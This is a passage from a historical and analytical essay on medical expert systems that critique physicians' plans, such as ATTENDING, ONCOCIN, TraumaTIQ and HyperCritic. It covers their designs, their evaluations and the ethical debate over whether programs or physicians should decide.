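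The program's paragraph starts with the anesthetist's choice of thiopental. It describes bronchospasm as a "conceivable risk" of the drug in a patient with asthma, and hypotension as a "possible risk" in a patient with hypovolemia. It then offers ketamine as an alternative that supports the blood pressure, which helps to avoid hypotension, and widens the airways, which suppresses bronchospasm. The anesthetist decides which drug to give.

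An oracle program given the same case might have printed only that the patient should receive ketamine. An anesthetist who had intended to use thiopental would then have had to work out whether the program had found a problem with thiopental or had rated ketamine only slightly better. ATTENDING's paragraph removes most of that doubt by describing the two dangers, connecting each to a fact about this patient, and giving the property of ketamine that reduces it. The anesthetist can therefore check the argument against what he knows. If he has just examined the patient and is sure that the blood volume is normal, he can disregard the point about blood pressure and still consider the point about asthma.

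ATTENDING's reasons are also more useful than MYCIN's, which left out why growth in clumps should point to *Staphylococcus*. ATTENDING's text includes the reason ketamine suits a patient with asthma. But the program probably took this reason from a stored fragment rather than deriving it from a model of the lungs, so it could not have answered a further question about how the drug widens the airways.

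An anesthetist reading the paragraph cannot tell whether "conceivable" and "possible" mean different degrees of risk. The paragraph is also one-sided, although Rennels and Miller describe ATTENDING as a program that discusses the pros and cons of the physician's plan and of any reasonable alternatives. It lists two risks of thiopental and two advantages of ketamine, but no advantages of thiopental or risks of ketamine. Most anesthetists would read this as a recommendation to use ketamine. The anesthetist still makes the choice, but the program has already selected the alternative and the arguments that he will consider.

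A critic's output also depends on its user. If a second anesthetist had proposed ketamine for the same man, the critique would have had to start from ketamine, and the two objections to thiopental would not have applied to the plan. An oracle would have given both anesthetists the same answer from the same facts about the patient.

### What changed from the oracle model

ATTENDING takes the physician's own idea as an input, whereas INTERNIST-1, which followed the oracle model, gave its users no way to enter theirs. ATTENDING also leaves more of the reasoning to the physician, who has to produce a complete plan before the program contributes anything and weigh the critique afterwards.

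The other two features partly remain. The physician still supplies all the information about the patient, and the menus determine what he can enter. A critic of this type adds to his typing, since he has to describe the plan as well as the patient. MYCIN's users had to answer many questions, but they did not have to specify a treatment first. Critiquing also does not reduce the medical knowledge that the builders have to put into the program. A critic needs to cover all the plans that a reasonable anesthetist might consider, whereas a program that always recommends its own choice can omit the techniques it never uses.

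A critic can accept several good answers. Rennels and Miller expected critiquing to be most useful in fields such as anesthesia, where physicians' practices differ widely and much depends on subjective judgment. Gertner traces these differences to training, expertise and available equipment, and argues that a critic can accommodate them by allowing a range of solutions. The disagreement among specialists in the MYCIN evaluation supports this argument, since a program that allows only one treatment will often contradict a competent physician. Perry Miller also had ethical and legal reasons for leaving the plan to the physician.

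But the builders still decide which plans are acceptable when they choose the arcs and write the risks and preferences. An anesthetist at a hospital with different habits may get objections to a plan that his colleagues consider normal. Rennels and Miller list variation between experts and between institutions among the problems that the programs in their review had not solved. Critiquing makes disagreement easier to handle because the program does not have to name a single best plan, but its comments still reflect its builders' opinions.

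### VQ-ATTENDING and the goals of treatment

Perry Miller also applied the approach to intensive care with VQ-ATTENDING, which writes a critique of a physician's proposed ventilator settings. The physician enters basic medical information, the latest measurements of the gases in the patient's arterial blood, and both the current and the proposed settings.

Ventilator Manager, an earlier Stanford program for the same task, worked differently. It took readings from the monitors, which spared the staff much of the typing that VQ-ATTENDING later required. It then assigned the patient to a stage of treatment, such as controlled breathing or assisted breathing. When a patient had spent at least 30 minutes on controlled breathing, was getting enough air and had a stable circulation, it could suggest moving to assisted breathing. It did not weigh competing options.

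VQ-ATTENDING divides its knowledge into strategy and tactics. Strategy covers the goals of treatment, such as getting enough oxygen into the blood, and tactics covers the ways of reaching them, such as raising the share of oxygen in the air that the ventilator delivers. The program uses If-Then rules to infer which goals apply to the patient. It discusses these goals first and then uses them to analyze the physician's ventilator settings. ATTENDING compared a plan with its alternatives by their risks but had no separate stage for working out what the plan should achieve.

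In Rennels and Miller's example, the patient has raised pressure inside the skull. The oxygen pressure in his arterial blood is 40 mm Hg, which is dangerously low. The carbon dioxide pressure is 44 mm Hg, and the pH is 7.60, which is too alkaline. The physician proposes two changes.

| Ventilator setting | Current | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of oxygen in the delivered air | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Volume of each breath | 800 cm³ | 800 cm³ |
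| Breaths per minute | 8 | 11 |
| Pressure kept in the lungs after breathing out (PEEP) | 10 cm H₂O | 12 cm H₂O |

The program's primary goal is an adequate level of oxygen in the blood. Its secondary goals are to avoid oxygen toxicity (lung damage from too much oxygen) and the risks of high PEEP. The primary goal may override the secondary ones when it is urgent.

It then applies these goals to the settings. The physician wants to leave the oxygen at 0.6. Because the shortage is urgent, the critique suggests that pure oxygen may be worthwhile, at least until the patient is stable, but notes that more than 0.6 may be toxic over a long period. The physician also wants to raise the PEEP slightly. The critique notes that this may worsen the pressure in the skull and suggests trying pure oxygen first, though more PEEP may eventually be necessary. A separate analysis covers the ventilation part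 of the plan.

This critique goes further than the one about thiopental. It objects to something the physician had decided to leave alone, which a program that commented only on changes would have missed. It also recommends an order of action and states the standard behind its criticism, so a physician who disagrees can tell whether he rejects the goal or only the means of reaching it.

The example also contains a conflict between goals. There are two ways to get more oxygen into the blood, but more oxygen in the air may damage the lungs, and more PEEP may raise the pressure in the skull. The program handles this by ranking one goal above the others. Rennels and Miller still list conflicts between goals as an open question. One clear emergency does not settle it, because the ranking is easy when the patient is desperately short of oxygen. It would be much harder if the shortage were mild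 and the pressure in the skull were already close to a dangerous level.

They also leave open what the program should do if the physician's goals differ from the ones it has inferred, a question that matters more for the idea of critiquing.

The faster breathing rate in this example shows how that could happen. With 800 cm³ per breath, going from 8 to 11 breaths a minute raises the air delivered from 6.4 to 8.8 liters a minute, so the patient loses more carbon dioxide. This tends to lower the pressure in the skull, but it also makes the blood more alkaline, and this patient's blood is already too alkaline. A physician worried mainly about the brain might accept the change in the blood for a short time, while one worried mainly about the blood would not want the faster rate. VQ-ATTENDING receives only the number 11, which doesn't indicate which result the physician wants or whether he has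 considered both.

VQ-ATTENDING takes the physician's settings as input but works out the goals itself, so it still follows the oracle model for goals. If it infers the wrong goal, it may criticize a sensible plan for failing to do something the physician never intended. Rennels and Miller propose that the program critique the plan's goals as well as its tactics. To do that, it would have to ask the physician for his goals or infer them from his settings. Asking would require even more typing, and inferring would be unreliable because the same change of settings can serve different purposes.

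### HT-ATTENDING and the step to diagnosis

HT-ATTENDING critiques drug treatment for essential hypertension, which is high blood pressure without an identifiable cause. Unlike care in the operating room, this treatment lasts for years, and the physician normally has time to read a critique and change the prescription later. An abstract of the Yale project in the grants database Grantome lists two further aims: ESSENTIAL-ATTENDING, a set of tools for building critics in other fields of medicine, and a critic for the differential diagnosis of syncope, or fainting.

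The plan for a syncope program shows that Perry Miller did not intend to restrict critiquing to treatment. But ATTENDING's method would have to change to critique a diagnosis. In *Medical Plan-Analysis*, Miller (1983) centers his approach on discussing risks and the trade-offs between them. These risks come from actions, such as injecting thiopental. Suspecting that a patient fainted because of an abnormal heart rhythm does not in itself carry such risks. To critique that suspicion, a program has to compare it with the findings and with other diseases that could explain them, which is closer to how INTERNIST-1 scored a disease.

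### Prototypes and their evaluation

All of these programs were research prototypes. In 1983 Perry Miller's group was using ATTENDING experimentally to teach anesthesia residents. Critiquing suits teaching because residents have to learn to form their own plans, and a program that supplied a plan would do the exercise for them. Teaching also carries less risk, since residents can practice on invented patients.

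Five years later, none of the programs that Rennels and Miller reviewed was in clinical use. They describe this work as exploratory programming, in which researchers build part of a solution to learn what the problem is. ATTENDING succeeded by that standard, because it showed that a program could take an anesthetist's plan, find relevant risks and alternatives, and discuss them in readable English. A few well-chosen examples can establish that, but not how often the comments are right or whether anesthetists who read them treat patients better.

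Rennels and Miller report small tests of other programs in the same review. The Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which helped physicians adjust the dose of a heart drug, ran on the records of 19 patients. It detected toxicity in all four patients who developed it, each time before their physicians did, and raised no false alarms in the other 15. In a test of a ventilator alarm system with 157 patients after heart surgery, researchers asked the nurses what they thought of 476 alarms. The review gives no comparable results for ATTENDING or VQ-ATTENDING.

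A critic is also harder to test than MYCIN was. The judges in the MYCIN study could compare ten prescriptions for each patient, but ATTENDING produces comments that depend on the plan someone enters. To test it, researchers would need to enter good and bad plans for the same patients and have specialists check whether the program finds the real faults without raising trivial ones. They would also need a separate experiment to see whether physicians improve their plans after reading the comments.

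Perry Miller's group planned both kinds of test for HT-ATTENDING. A proposal for fiscal 1988, also in Grantome, describes a controlled experiment at Yale's Primary Care Center, followed by a period of clinical use in which the group would try changes to the program. The group also planned to send 25 critiques of varying complexity to outside hypertension specialists, who would check the program's medical knowledge.

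## Other ways to build a critic: ONCOCIN, HyperCritic and TraumaTIQ

A critiquing program needs something to compare the physician's plan with. *Critiquing systems for decision support* (Irandoust, 2006), a survey for the Canadian defence department, distinguishes two methods. In differential critiquing, the program works out its own solution and comments on where the user's differs. In analytic critiquing, it checks the user's solution against stated criteria without producing a full solution of its own.

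A spelling checker is an analytic critic because it can find a misspelled word in a letter without being able to write the letter itself. JANUS, a program for kitchen designers, is also analytic and has rules about badly arranged units. Irandoust counts ATTENDING as differential because it used its own solution generator to evaluate each part of the anesthetist's plan.

The amount of medical knowledge a critiquing program needs depends on its method. A differential critic must be able to plan the patient's whole treatment before it can comment on someone else's plan, while an analytic critic can be useful with only a few criteria.

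Irandoust also collects objections to the differential method. Two very different plans may both be good, yet the program will report the difference as a fault. If the plans have little in common, the program can only recommend its own, not explain what is wrong with the user's. Users may also start shaping their work to match the program's. These objections matter less where everyone has agreed on one plan in advance, and experimental cancer treatment comes unusually close to that.

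### ONCOCIN and the cancer protocols

*An Expert System for Oncology Protocol Management*, by Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues, describes the Stanford program ONCOCIN before it became a critic. It helped physicians follow protocols, which are formal experiments comparing treatments for one type of cancer. Patients who qualify receive one of the treatments at random. A document of 40 to 60 pages specifies the drugs, sometimes as many as eight or ten, and the data to collect. A major cancer center may run 30 to 60 protocols at once. Physicians in a busy clinic often relied on memory for doses and tests, so some patients suffered unnecessary side effects or got too little treatment.

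After examining a patient, the physician entered the day's findings into ONCOCIN at a terminal. The program already had the data from earlier visits. It then followed an ordered list of steps to choose the drugs and doses, recommend tests, and set the time until the next visit. Rules supplied the details. For example, one rule set the dose at 75% of the previous one for patients who were restarting treatment after an aborted cycle and had acceptable blood counts.

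The builders could take most of this knowledge from the protocol documents. They needed only a month to encode the rules of Stanford's most complex protocol, which was for a type of lung cancer. The physician could approve or change the recommendation, and the program recorded any changes. At this stage ONCOCIN was still an adviser that gave its answer first.

In 1983 Langlotz and Shortliffe adapted ONCOCIN to critique treatment plans. The physician now entered his own plan, and the program compared it with the one it had worked out. Van der Lei (1991), in *Critiquing Based on Computer-Stored Medical Records*, describes this type of program as one that looks to the physician like a medical record but evaluates his decisions in the background and suggests alternatives when necessary.

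Comparing the two solutions required new parts. Silverman and Wenig (1993), in *Engineering expert critics for cooperative systems*, cite the ONCOCIN work among their examples. They describe a "difference analyser" that finds the differences between the solutions and selects those worth raising with the user. It then looks for the explanation that disturbs the user's own solution least. Another part turns the result into sentences.

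In an invented case, a patient received 100 milligrams of a drug last time. Today the dose should be 75% of that based on the white cell count, but 50% based on the platelet count. ONCOCIN has a rule to apply the larger reduction in this situation, so its own plan is 50 milligrams. If the physician enters 52, the difference is too small to mention, but if he enters 75, he has probably overlooked the platelets. Because the program records the rule that produced its figure, it can point to the platelet count as well as the 25-milligram difference.

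By 1985 the Stanford group had found that critiquing required additional knowledge of how protocols are structured. A likely reason is that ONCOCIN could originally recommend a dose by carrying out its steps in order, without representing what each step was for. If the physician in the example postpones treatment by a week and then gives the full 100 milligrams, an item-by-item comparison shows two differences, in the date and the dose. A cancer specialist would recognize a single decision to let the blood counts recover instead of reducing the dose. To comment sensibly on that decision, the program has to represent delay and dose reduction as two responses to the same problem and specify which is preferable under the protocol.

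ONCOCIN had an advantage over most critics because its standard was written down. Van der Lei argues that critiquing is meant for fields without an objective standard, and that where one exists, as in cancer protocols, a program can simply embody it. But the protocols did not cover every problem, and Shortliffe and colleagues report that physicians had to use their own judgment for the rest. The protocols were also part of experiments, which were run because nobody yet knew the best treatment for most cancers. A difference from ONCOCIN's plan therefore showed that the physician had departed from the protocol, but not that the patient would do worse.

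### TraumaTIQ and the goal behind an order

Gertner's program TraumaTIQ is a differential critic that compares a surgeon's plan with one from TraumAID 2.0, an expert system developed at the University of Pennsylvania for penetrating wounds of the chest and abdomen. A surgeon can't look up the plan for a particular patient with a gunshot or stab wound in a protocol, so TraumAID has to work one out. It uses rules to decide which goals to pursue, such as finding a source of bleeding, and a planner then arranges procedures to meet them. TraumAID revises its plan whenever it receives new information.

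TraumAID did well as an adviser. Gertner reports that expert judges compared its plans with the care patients actually received in 97 cases. They rated the actual care unacceptable in 14 cases and TraumAID's plan unacceptable in only 4. The most common faults in the physicians' care included risky tests without good justification, missing treatment and delays in urgent actions.

The builders still had to find a way to deliver these plans. Gertner rejects two ways of using TraumAID's output. If the physician takes it as orders, he has to give up his own judgment and wastes time reading it when he is already managing the patient well. If he takes it as a guide, it doesn't help him once he departs from it, which is when he may need help most. A critique avoids both problems because it starts from what the physician intends to do and appears only when something seems wrong.

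Emergency physicians do not have time to enter a complete plan the way ATTENDING's users did. TraumaTIQ instead receives orders as the physician gives them and updates its comments as the case develops. These comments can still help after an order is given, because many orders take time to carry out. For example, the physician can cancel a CT scan if the patient has not yet left for the scanner.

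An order does not include its purpose, however. For example, a CT scan of the abdomen might be meant to find internal bleeding or, in a patient with blood in the urine, to check for kidney damage. VQ-ATTENDING had the same difficulty with ventilator settings. TraumaTIQ tries to infer which of the possible goals an order is meant to serve, based on the patient's condition and the goals it predicts a physician would have.

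Once each order has a goal, the program can compare the two plans by purpose. Gertner's 1996 dissertation gives examples of four kinds of discrepancy. In the table, the examples for omission and procedure choice come from the gunshot case Gertner uses to introduce critiquing, and the other two are invented.

| Discrepancy | How the plans differ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The physician has not ordered something that TraumAID considers necessary | No chest X-ray, although the bullet may have travelled upward |
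| Commission | The physician's order serves no goal that TraumAID considers justified | A risky test for an injury that none of the findings suggest |
| Procedure choice | Both plans pursue the same goal by different means | A CT scan where an ordinary X-ray would give the same information sooner |
| Premature action | The physician orders something before a step that should precede it | Surgery before a quick X-ray that would show where to operate |

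A program that compared only the lists of orders would treat the CT scan as two mistakes, an unnecessary scan and a missing X-ray. TraumaTIQ can recognize that both tests are ways of looking for the same thing and comment once on the choice between them. This partly answers Irandoust's objection that a differential critic cannot explain what is wrong with the user's plan.

A weakness of this inference is that its expectations come largely from TraumAID's own assessment of the case. If a surgeon has an unusual but good reason for an order, the program may assign the order a more familiar purpose, or find no purpose and flag it as an error of commission. The surgeon would then have to recognize that the program had misinterpreted the order, with little attention to spare.

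To choose which discrepancies to mention, TraumaTIQ estimates the harm each error could do, which Gertner calls its disutility, and applies thresholds to these estimates. Gertner wanted the program to leave out anything the physician already knows, anything every likely user would know, and trivial differences of preference. This filter matters as much as the medical knowledge, because commenting on every difference would be as much of a burden to the physician as having to read TraumAID's whole plan.

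### The test on 97 plans

Gertner tested TraumaTIQ on 97 actual management plans. Three local trauma experts commented on the same plans, and Gertner counted how many of their comments the program had also made. TraumaTIQ made 48.3% of the comments that came from only one expert and 70.27% of those that came from two or more, a statistically significant relationship. The program's evaluation of the plans also helped predict how the experts rated each case overall.

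These results support the filter as well as the medical knowledge. When two experts independently notice the same fault, the fault is more likely to be real and important, and the program found such faults more often. The lower figure of 48.3% is less worrying because it includes comments that only one of three experts made, which may reflect that expert's personal preference. But the program still missed about three in ten of the faults that at least two experts noticed.

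The two percentages do not measure how often TraumaTIQ raised objections that the experts considered wrong or trivial, and the rate of such false alarms strongly affects whether physicians keep reading warnings. A program that objected to everything would score 100% on both measures, though the difference between the two figures suggests that TraumaTIQ was more selective than that. Another limitation is that the experts were local, so they may have shared some habits with the surgeons who contributed to TraumAID.

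The plans came from patients whose treatment had already ended, so this test, like MYCIN's, measured agreement with experts, not whether the program's comments help physicians treat patients better.

### The adviser inside a differential critic

For both ONCOCIN and TraumaTIQ, researchers first built a program that could recommend a complete treatment, and later added the parts that compare its plan with the physician's. The original program remained intact inside the critic.

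The Pennsylvania group itself treated critiquing as a way of delivering advice. *CLiFF Notes* (Stone and Levison, 1995) collects that laboratory's research summaries for 1994, including one by Sandra Carberry on how TraumAID should communicate with the trauma team. She writes that its messages could contain either a full management plan or a critique, and lists other choices such as text or speech. She also proposes adapting the wording to the reader. Based on the same medical conclusion, the program could remind an experienced surgeon of a procedure but suggest it to a resident, since a reminder implies that the reader already knows the point and has overlooked it.

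A differential critic therefore relies on its own knowledge as much as an oracle does, but presents that knowledge differently. Calling a surgeon's order unnecessary requires as much confidence in TraumAID's analysis as printing TraumAID's plan would. TraumaTIQ also inherits TraumAID's mistakes. When TraumAID's plan is unacceptable, TraumaTIQ may object to a surgeon who is doing the right thing. If the surgeon has made the same mistake as TraumAID, TraumaTIQ will find no difference and produce no criticism.

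The change in presentation still helps the physician, who gets comments on his own plan, as with ATTENDING, and only where it differs from the program's plan. But a developer who thinks no program has enough medical knowledge to be an oracle has the same reason to distrust a differential critic.

### HyperCritic and the family doctor's records

HyperCritic, which Johan van der Lei and his colleagues developed in Rotterdam, comments on how general practitioners treat essential hypertension, which HT-ATTENDING also covered, but does not work out a treatment itself. Another critic for the same condition, HT-Advisor, was available on the American Medical Association's electronic network, where physicians dialled in and submitted the case and the drugs they intended to prescribe. HyperCritic instead took all its information from ELIAS, a medical record system that had replaced paper in some Dutch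 practices, and its builders ruled out asking the physician any questions.

Van der Lei separates knowledge of how to critique from knowledge of medicine. He illustrates this with CARE, an older American reminder program that has a rule warning against beta blockers, a class of blood pressure drugs, in patients with Raynaud's disease, a circulation disorder of the fingers and toes. Removing the drug and the disease from that rule leaves a general procedure:

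1. For any drug that the physician starts, look up its known contraindications (conditions that make it unsuitable).
2. Check whether the patient's record contains any of them.
3. Report each one that it contains.

HyperCritic has procedures like this one and stores the medical facts separately. To cover a new drug, the builders add its facts without changing the procedures. The program first works out from the record what the physician did at a visit, such as starting a drug, raising a dose or replacing one drug with another. It then applies four types of task to each action.

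| Task | What the program checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Did the physician do what should come before this action? | Testing kidney function before starting an ACE inhibitor, a blood pressure drug |
| Selection | Does the patient have a condition that makes the action less suitable? | Raynaud's disease in a patient starting a beta blocker |
| Monitoring | Has the physician carried out the regular checks that the action requires? | Measuring potassium in a patient taking thiazides, which are diuretics |
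| Responding | Has something happened that calls for a change? | A side effect of the drug |

The program can run all of these checks without choosing a drug itself. It does not diagnose hypertension and starts only after the physician has recorded that diagnosis. It flags a missing test that appears necessary, but not a test that seems to lack a reason, because the reason may not have been recorded.

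Irandoust expects analytic critics to interrupt more, because they guide users through the task, and differential critics to wait for a nearly finished result. But TraumaTIQ, a differential critic, comments during treatment, while HyperCritic, an analytic critic, reads what the physician has already recorded. When a critic comments is evidently a separate design choice from how it finds faults.

### HyperCritic against eight physicians

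The evaluation appeared in van der Lei's thesis and in the *Lancet*. The researchers randomly selected 20 of 183 eligible patients in two group practices. The records covered 243 visits. The reviewers were two hospital internists, three general practitioners who had published on cardiovascular disease, and three ordinary general practitioners. Each reviewer first wrote comments independently. In a second round, each received all eight reviewers' comments, including his own, and judged whether each comment was correct. The researchers also sent them the comments that only HyperCritic had made, described simply as "additional comments".

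One visit shows how much the reviewers disagreed. The patient's blood pressure had risen to 160/100, and the general practitioner doubled the dose of one drug and added another. The list for that visit contained five comments. Seven of the eight reviewers accepted one comment, five accepted each of two others, and two accepted each of the remaining two, so only one comment had the support of at least six reviewers.

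Van der Lei, Musen and colleagues (1991), in *Comparison of computer-aided and human review of general practitioners' management of hypertension*, report 468 comments altogether. Six or more physicians judged 260 of them correct, and HyperCritic had made 118 of these 260, or 45%. For each reviewer they also calculated an index of merit:

index of merit = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Sensitivity is the share of correct comments that a reviewer made, and specificity is the share of incorrect comments that the reviewer avoided. On a score that combines the two, a perfect reviewer gets 1 and one who comments at random gets about 0. HyperCritic scored 0.62, and the physicians scored between 0.30 and 0.56.

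These figures cannot all refer to the same set of comments. With a sensitivity of 45%, even a program that never made a wrong comment would have an index of only 0.45. The score of 0.62 must therefore come from a different, presumably narrower set, which fits the statement that HyperCritic did better "in its limited domain". Its result in that domain is impressive, because it did better than the physicians even though they had helped to set the standard, which probably favored them. However, HyperCritic missed more than half of all the comments that the panel thought worth making.

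Van der Lei and colleagues give three main reasons for the 142 missed comments: too little information in the records, too little medical agreement, and gaps in HyperCritic's stored knowledge. The builders could fill the knowledge gaps themselves. The researchers recognized that solving the other two problems would require better records and accepted guidelines.

In one printed record, a patient taking captopril developed a rash, and the general practitioner noted that the drug might be the cause. A week later the practitioner thought this less likely, because the rash had not affected all the sun-exposed skin and the patient had taken the drug for a long time. He continued the treatment. ELIAS always coded prescriptions and laboratory results, but physicians could write reasoning like this as ordinary text. A program that read only the codes might criticize the practitioner for ignoring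 a side effect he had considered.

### How far analytic critics escape

HyperCritic shows that a critic can find faults without containing a complete adviser. If two of six possible drugs are unsuitable for a patient, HyperCritic can warn against those two and leave the physician to choose among the other four. A differential critic would have to pick one of the four and then decide whether to object to the other three.

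But each criterion still contains a piece of advice. The warning about beta blockers and Raynaud's disease is only as good as the medical fact behind it, which an adviser would also use. Silverman and Wenig describe expert critics as producing their own solutions to selected aspects of a problem, although such critics usually cannot solve the whole problem. An analytic critic therefore covers less than an oracle, but it presents its judgments on those aspects with the same authority.

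The advantage also shrinks as the builders add criteria. Suppose they add a cost rule that excludes two of the four remaining drugs and a side-effect rule that excludes one more. Only one drug is left, and a program that objects to every other choice is effectively recommending it. To keep an analytic critic from becoming an adviser, its builders have to choose some questions for it to leave open.

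Silence from HyperCritic also means less than silence from a differential critic, which makes no comment when it would have done roughly the same as the physician. A treatment that HyperCritic does not criticize has passed only a limited set of checks and may still be a poor choice. A physician who takes this silence as approval overestimates what the program knows.

The analytic method is harder to apply to diagnosis than to treatment. Irandoust cites Rhein-Desel and Puppe, who considered critiquing not very promising for medical diagnosis and tried combining a standard diagnostic program with a check for obvious mistakes. Irandoust adds that the literature does not explain why critiquing should work for design but fail for diagnosis, when both are complex.

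Part of the explanation may be that a program critiquing a diagnosis has to compare it with the alternatives, as Perry Miller's planned syncope critic would also have had to do. An analytic critic can point out that a suspected disease doesn't explain the patient's jaundice, but the correct diagnosis may leave some findings unexplained too. To judge how serious the objection is, the program has to evaluate the other diseases, which makes it a differential critic.

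## The ethical and legal argument: who decides and who answers for it

A differential critic contains a complete adviser, so anyone who prefers it to an oracle needs a reason other than better medical knowledge. Perry Miller offered three kinds of reason in 1983, when he wrote in *ATTENDING* that critiquing "may avoid certain social, medical, and medicolegal drawbacks" of programs that in effect tell a physician what to do. "Medicolegal" refers to the legal consequences of medical decisions, such as lawsuits by injured patients. In *Medical Plan-Analysis*, he called the advantages of critiquing "potential".

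The social drawback is presumably that physicians dislike taking instructions from a machine, since Perry Miller also expected them to accept critiquing more readily. The medical drawback probably concerns fields like anesthesia, where a program that allows only one plan will often exclude another that is just as good. The legal drawback depends on who is responsible for the harm when a program's advice is wrong.

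All three were predictions. Perry Miller was using his prototype to teach residents, and no physician had yet defended a decision in court by citing one of its critiques.

### Open questions in 1985

Randolph Miller, a physician, came to the same problems through his work on diagnosis. He wrote *Ethical and Legal Issues Related to the Use of Computer Programs* (1985) with Schaffner, a philosopher, and Meisel, a lawyer. They asked when it is appropriate to use a medical program, who should use it and how, and what legal status a program has if it gives medical advice. They also asked how regulators, physicians and patients can find out whether a program is safe, whether programs will communicate well enough to prevent harmful misunderstandings, and how to balance keeping records confidential with sharing them among staff.

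They held overall that there were few if any definitive answers, including on users' competence and on liability (the legal duty to compensate someone for harm). The article is therefore not evidence that the law favored one design over another.

Randolph Miller later co-wrote several guiding principles on these questions (Goodman, Cushman and Miller, 2014, in *Ethics in Biomedical and Health Informatics*). One is that software should not be allowed to overrule a human decision. Another is that its users should be clinically qualified and properly trained to use it.

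A critiquing system partly enforces the rule about qualified users. Anyone who can read a chart could answer most of MYCIN's questions and receive a prescription, whereas a user of ATTENDING has to propose a complete anesthetic plan. This is a weak safeguard, because someone with no training could still pick menu items at random, but the program does not give a finished plan to a person who could not have made one.

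The question about misunderstandings applies to critiquing systems at least as much as to oracles. ATTENDING's words for degrees of risk are easier to misread than a dose in milligrams, and an anesthetist who takes "conceivable" to mean "negligible" might ignore a danger that the builders considered serious.

### The physician's responsibility

The most familiar argument against the oracle model starts from the fact that the physician is responsible for the patient. Its premises are:

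1. The physician has to answer to the patient for the treatment.
2. Nobody can answer for a decision without having judged for himself that it is right.
3. A physician who simply accepts a program's answer has not made that judgment.

Physicians must therefore form their own judgment, and a program should be designed so that they do. ATTENDING meets this requirement because it can only critique a plan that the anesthetist has already made.

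The argument's weak point is its second premise. Physicians often act on conclusions they have not checked. A physician who reads that a patient's blood potassium is dangerously low does not repeat the measurement before treating it. When a pathologist reports that a sample contains cancer, the surgeon usually operates without looking through the microscope, and might not be able to interpret the sample if he did. Nobody thinks either physician has given up responsibility for the patient. If physicians may rely on a laboratory and a specialist, it is not obvious why they may not rely on a program.

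Someone defending the argument can point to two differences. First, the pathologist is a licensed professional who answers for her report, and the surgeon can telephone her if it does not fit what he has seen. A program cannot be held responsible, so unless its developer or the hospital accepts responsibility for its errors, only the physician is left to answer for them. Second, the laboratory answers one question the physician has chosen, and he then combines the result with everything else he knows, whereas INTERNIST-1 did the combining as well.

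The point about accountability depends on arrangements that people can change. Laboratories have quality controls because people set them up, and a hospital could monitor a program's error rate in the same way. Treatment programs would also need regular updates. Randolph Miller estimates that the findings known to occur in a typical disease change by about 1 to 3% a year, while the list of available drugs and preferred treatments has a half-life of only a few years. At 2% a year, about 82% of a disease profile would be unchanged after a decade. If half of the preferred treatments changed every four years, less than a fifth would be unchanged after the same period. Without maintenance, a program that critiques treatment plans would therefore become unreliable much sooner than a diagnostic program like INTERNIST-1.

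The point about scope is stronger. A physician who hands over the whole case has little to check the answer against. He could still work through the case himself after reading the program's conclusion, as he might after reading a specialist's letter. The argument from responsibility requires him to judge at some point, but not necessarily first. To justify preferring ATTENDING's order, one must also show that people judge less independently once they have seen an answer, which is a question for experiments.

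A more modest version of the second premise survives the objection. A responsible physician needs good grounds for relying on an answer and must be able to notice when it does not fit the patient. An oracle with a proven record could meet these requirements for a narrow task, as automatic electrocardiogram readings arguably do. INTERNIST-1 could not, because its developers had found it too unreliable for clinical use.

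### Diagnosis without doctors

The objection about laboratories allows physicians to rely on programs. James Mazoué went further in his 1990 paper "Diagnosis without doctors", arguing that perhaps the program, rather than the physician, ought to diagnose. He was attacking what both sides called the Standard View, that diagnostic programs may be useful aids to physicians but cannot replace them. Randolph Miller replied the same year, in "Why the standard view is standard", that people, not machines, understand patients' problems.

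Mazoué's argument can be set out in four steps:

1. The more reliable diagnostician should make the diagnosis, because the patient's interest is in a correct one.
2. Human diagnosticians are prone to many kinds of error.
3. Collecting the findings and reasoning from them to a disease are independent tasks, so one party can do the first and another the second.
4. Programs have made enough progress for people to consider giving them the second task.

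Mazoué called the resulting arrangement "human-assisted computer diagnosis". The physician or nurse would still talk to the patient, feel the abdomen and draw blood, and the program would then work out the disease. This is close to the oracle model, but he offered it as a goal, whereas INTERNIST-1's developers had described their program as extending what a physician can do.

Mazoué first reverses the argument from responsibility. If a physician knows that a program diagnoses abdominal pain correctly more often than he does, but overrules it because he must answer for the decision, he protects his own role at the patient's expense. In Mazoué's view, taking responsibility could mean deciding whom to trust and then following that advice.

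Randolph Miller's reply concentrates on the third step. He argues that diagnosis involves more than attaching a disease name to a list of findings. In his later history of INTERNIST-1, he describes diagnosis as drawing out part of the patient's life story, including the patient's situation before the illness, how the illness appeared, how it has affected the patient's life, and how the patient understands and has responded to it. Physicians often collect this information over a long period, and what they learn at one stage affects what they look for next. Sometimes they treat the patient to find out what is wrong, because some illnesses respond to a specific treatment in a characteristic way.

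If this is right, the two tasks cannot easily be separated. When a patient has fever and headache, a physician who thinks of malaria asks about recent travel. One who doesn't may never learn that the patient came back from West Africa two weeks ago, and would then give the program a list of findings without the decisive one. The list also contains judgments. To enter "tenderness over the liver", someone has to decide that the patient winced because of the liver and not because the examiner's hands were cold.

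Mazoué fairly answers part of this by arguing that programs can also direct the collection of findings. INTERNIST-1 chose its questions according to the diseases it was considering, and it checked for kidney failure before asking about a test that kidney failure would distort. A program with malaria on its list could have asked about travel. But it could not detect that a patient was hiding something, or decide not to believe a patient who denied drinking. The interview would still depend on a person's judgment, even if the program chose the topics.

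The tests of the period don't settle the question in Mazoué's favor, because INTERNIST-1 and MYCIN both received findings that other people had already gathered and written up. The results show how well the programs reasoned from a good description of a patient, but not how well they would do with whatever a hurried user managed to enter.

Miller also claimed that efficient and ethical diagnosis requires broad knowledge of people as well as of diseases. For example, an 85-year-old woman with a shadow on her lung may have already decided against surgery and chemotherapy. A biopsy could show whether the shadow is cancer, but it could also injure her lung, and the result would not change her treatment. A program that requests whichever finding would best distinguish between its leading diagnoses will tend to request the biopsy, while her physician may reasonably settle for a diagnosis of "probably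 cancer".

This example shows that someone has to decide how much diagnosis a patient needs, but not that the same person must also be better than the program at naming the disease. A critic of Miller could accept everything he said about understanding patients and still want the program to name the disease. Miller's answer was that the state of the art in 1990 did not support the claim that more reliable programs could replace people. That is convincing for 1990 but not for all time, because it depends on how good the programs are.

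The 2014 principles make the dependence clearer. Goodman and colleagues write that specially trained people "remain, so far, best able to provide health care for other human beings", and conclude from this that software should not overrule a human decision. Like Mazoué, they let the better party decide, but the two arguments differ on who is better and on whether the relevant task is diagnosis or the whole of health care. By writing "so far", Goodman and colleagues concede that the answer could change.

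### When the less reliable party keeps the last word

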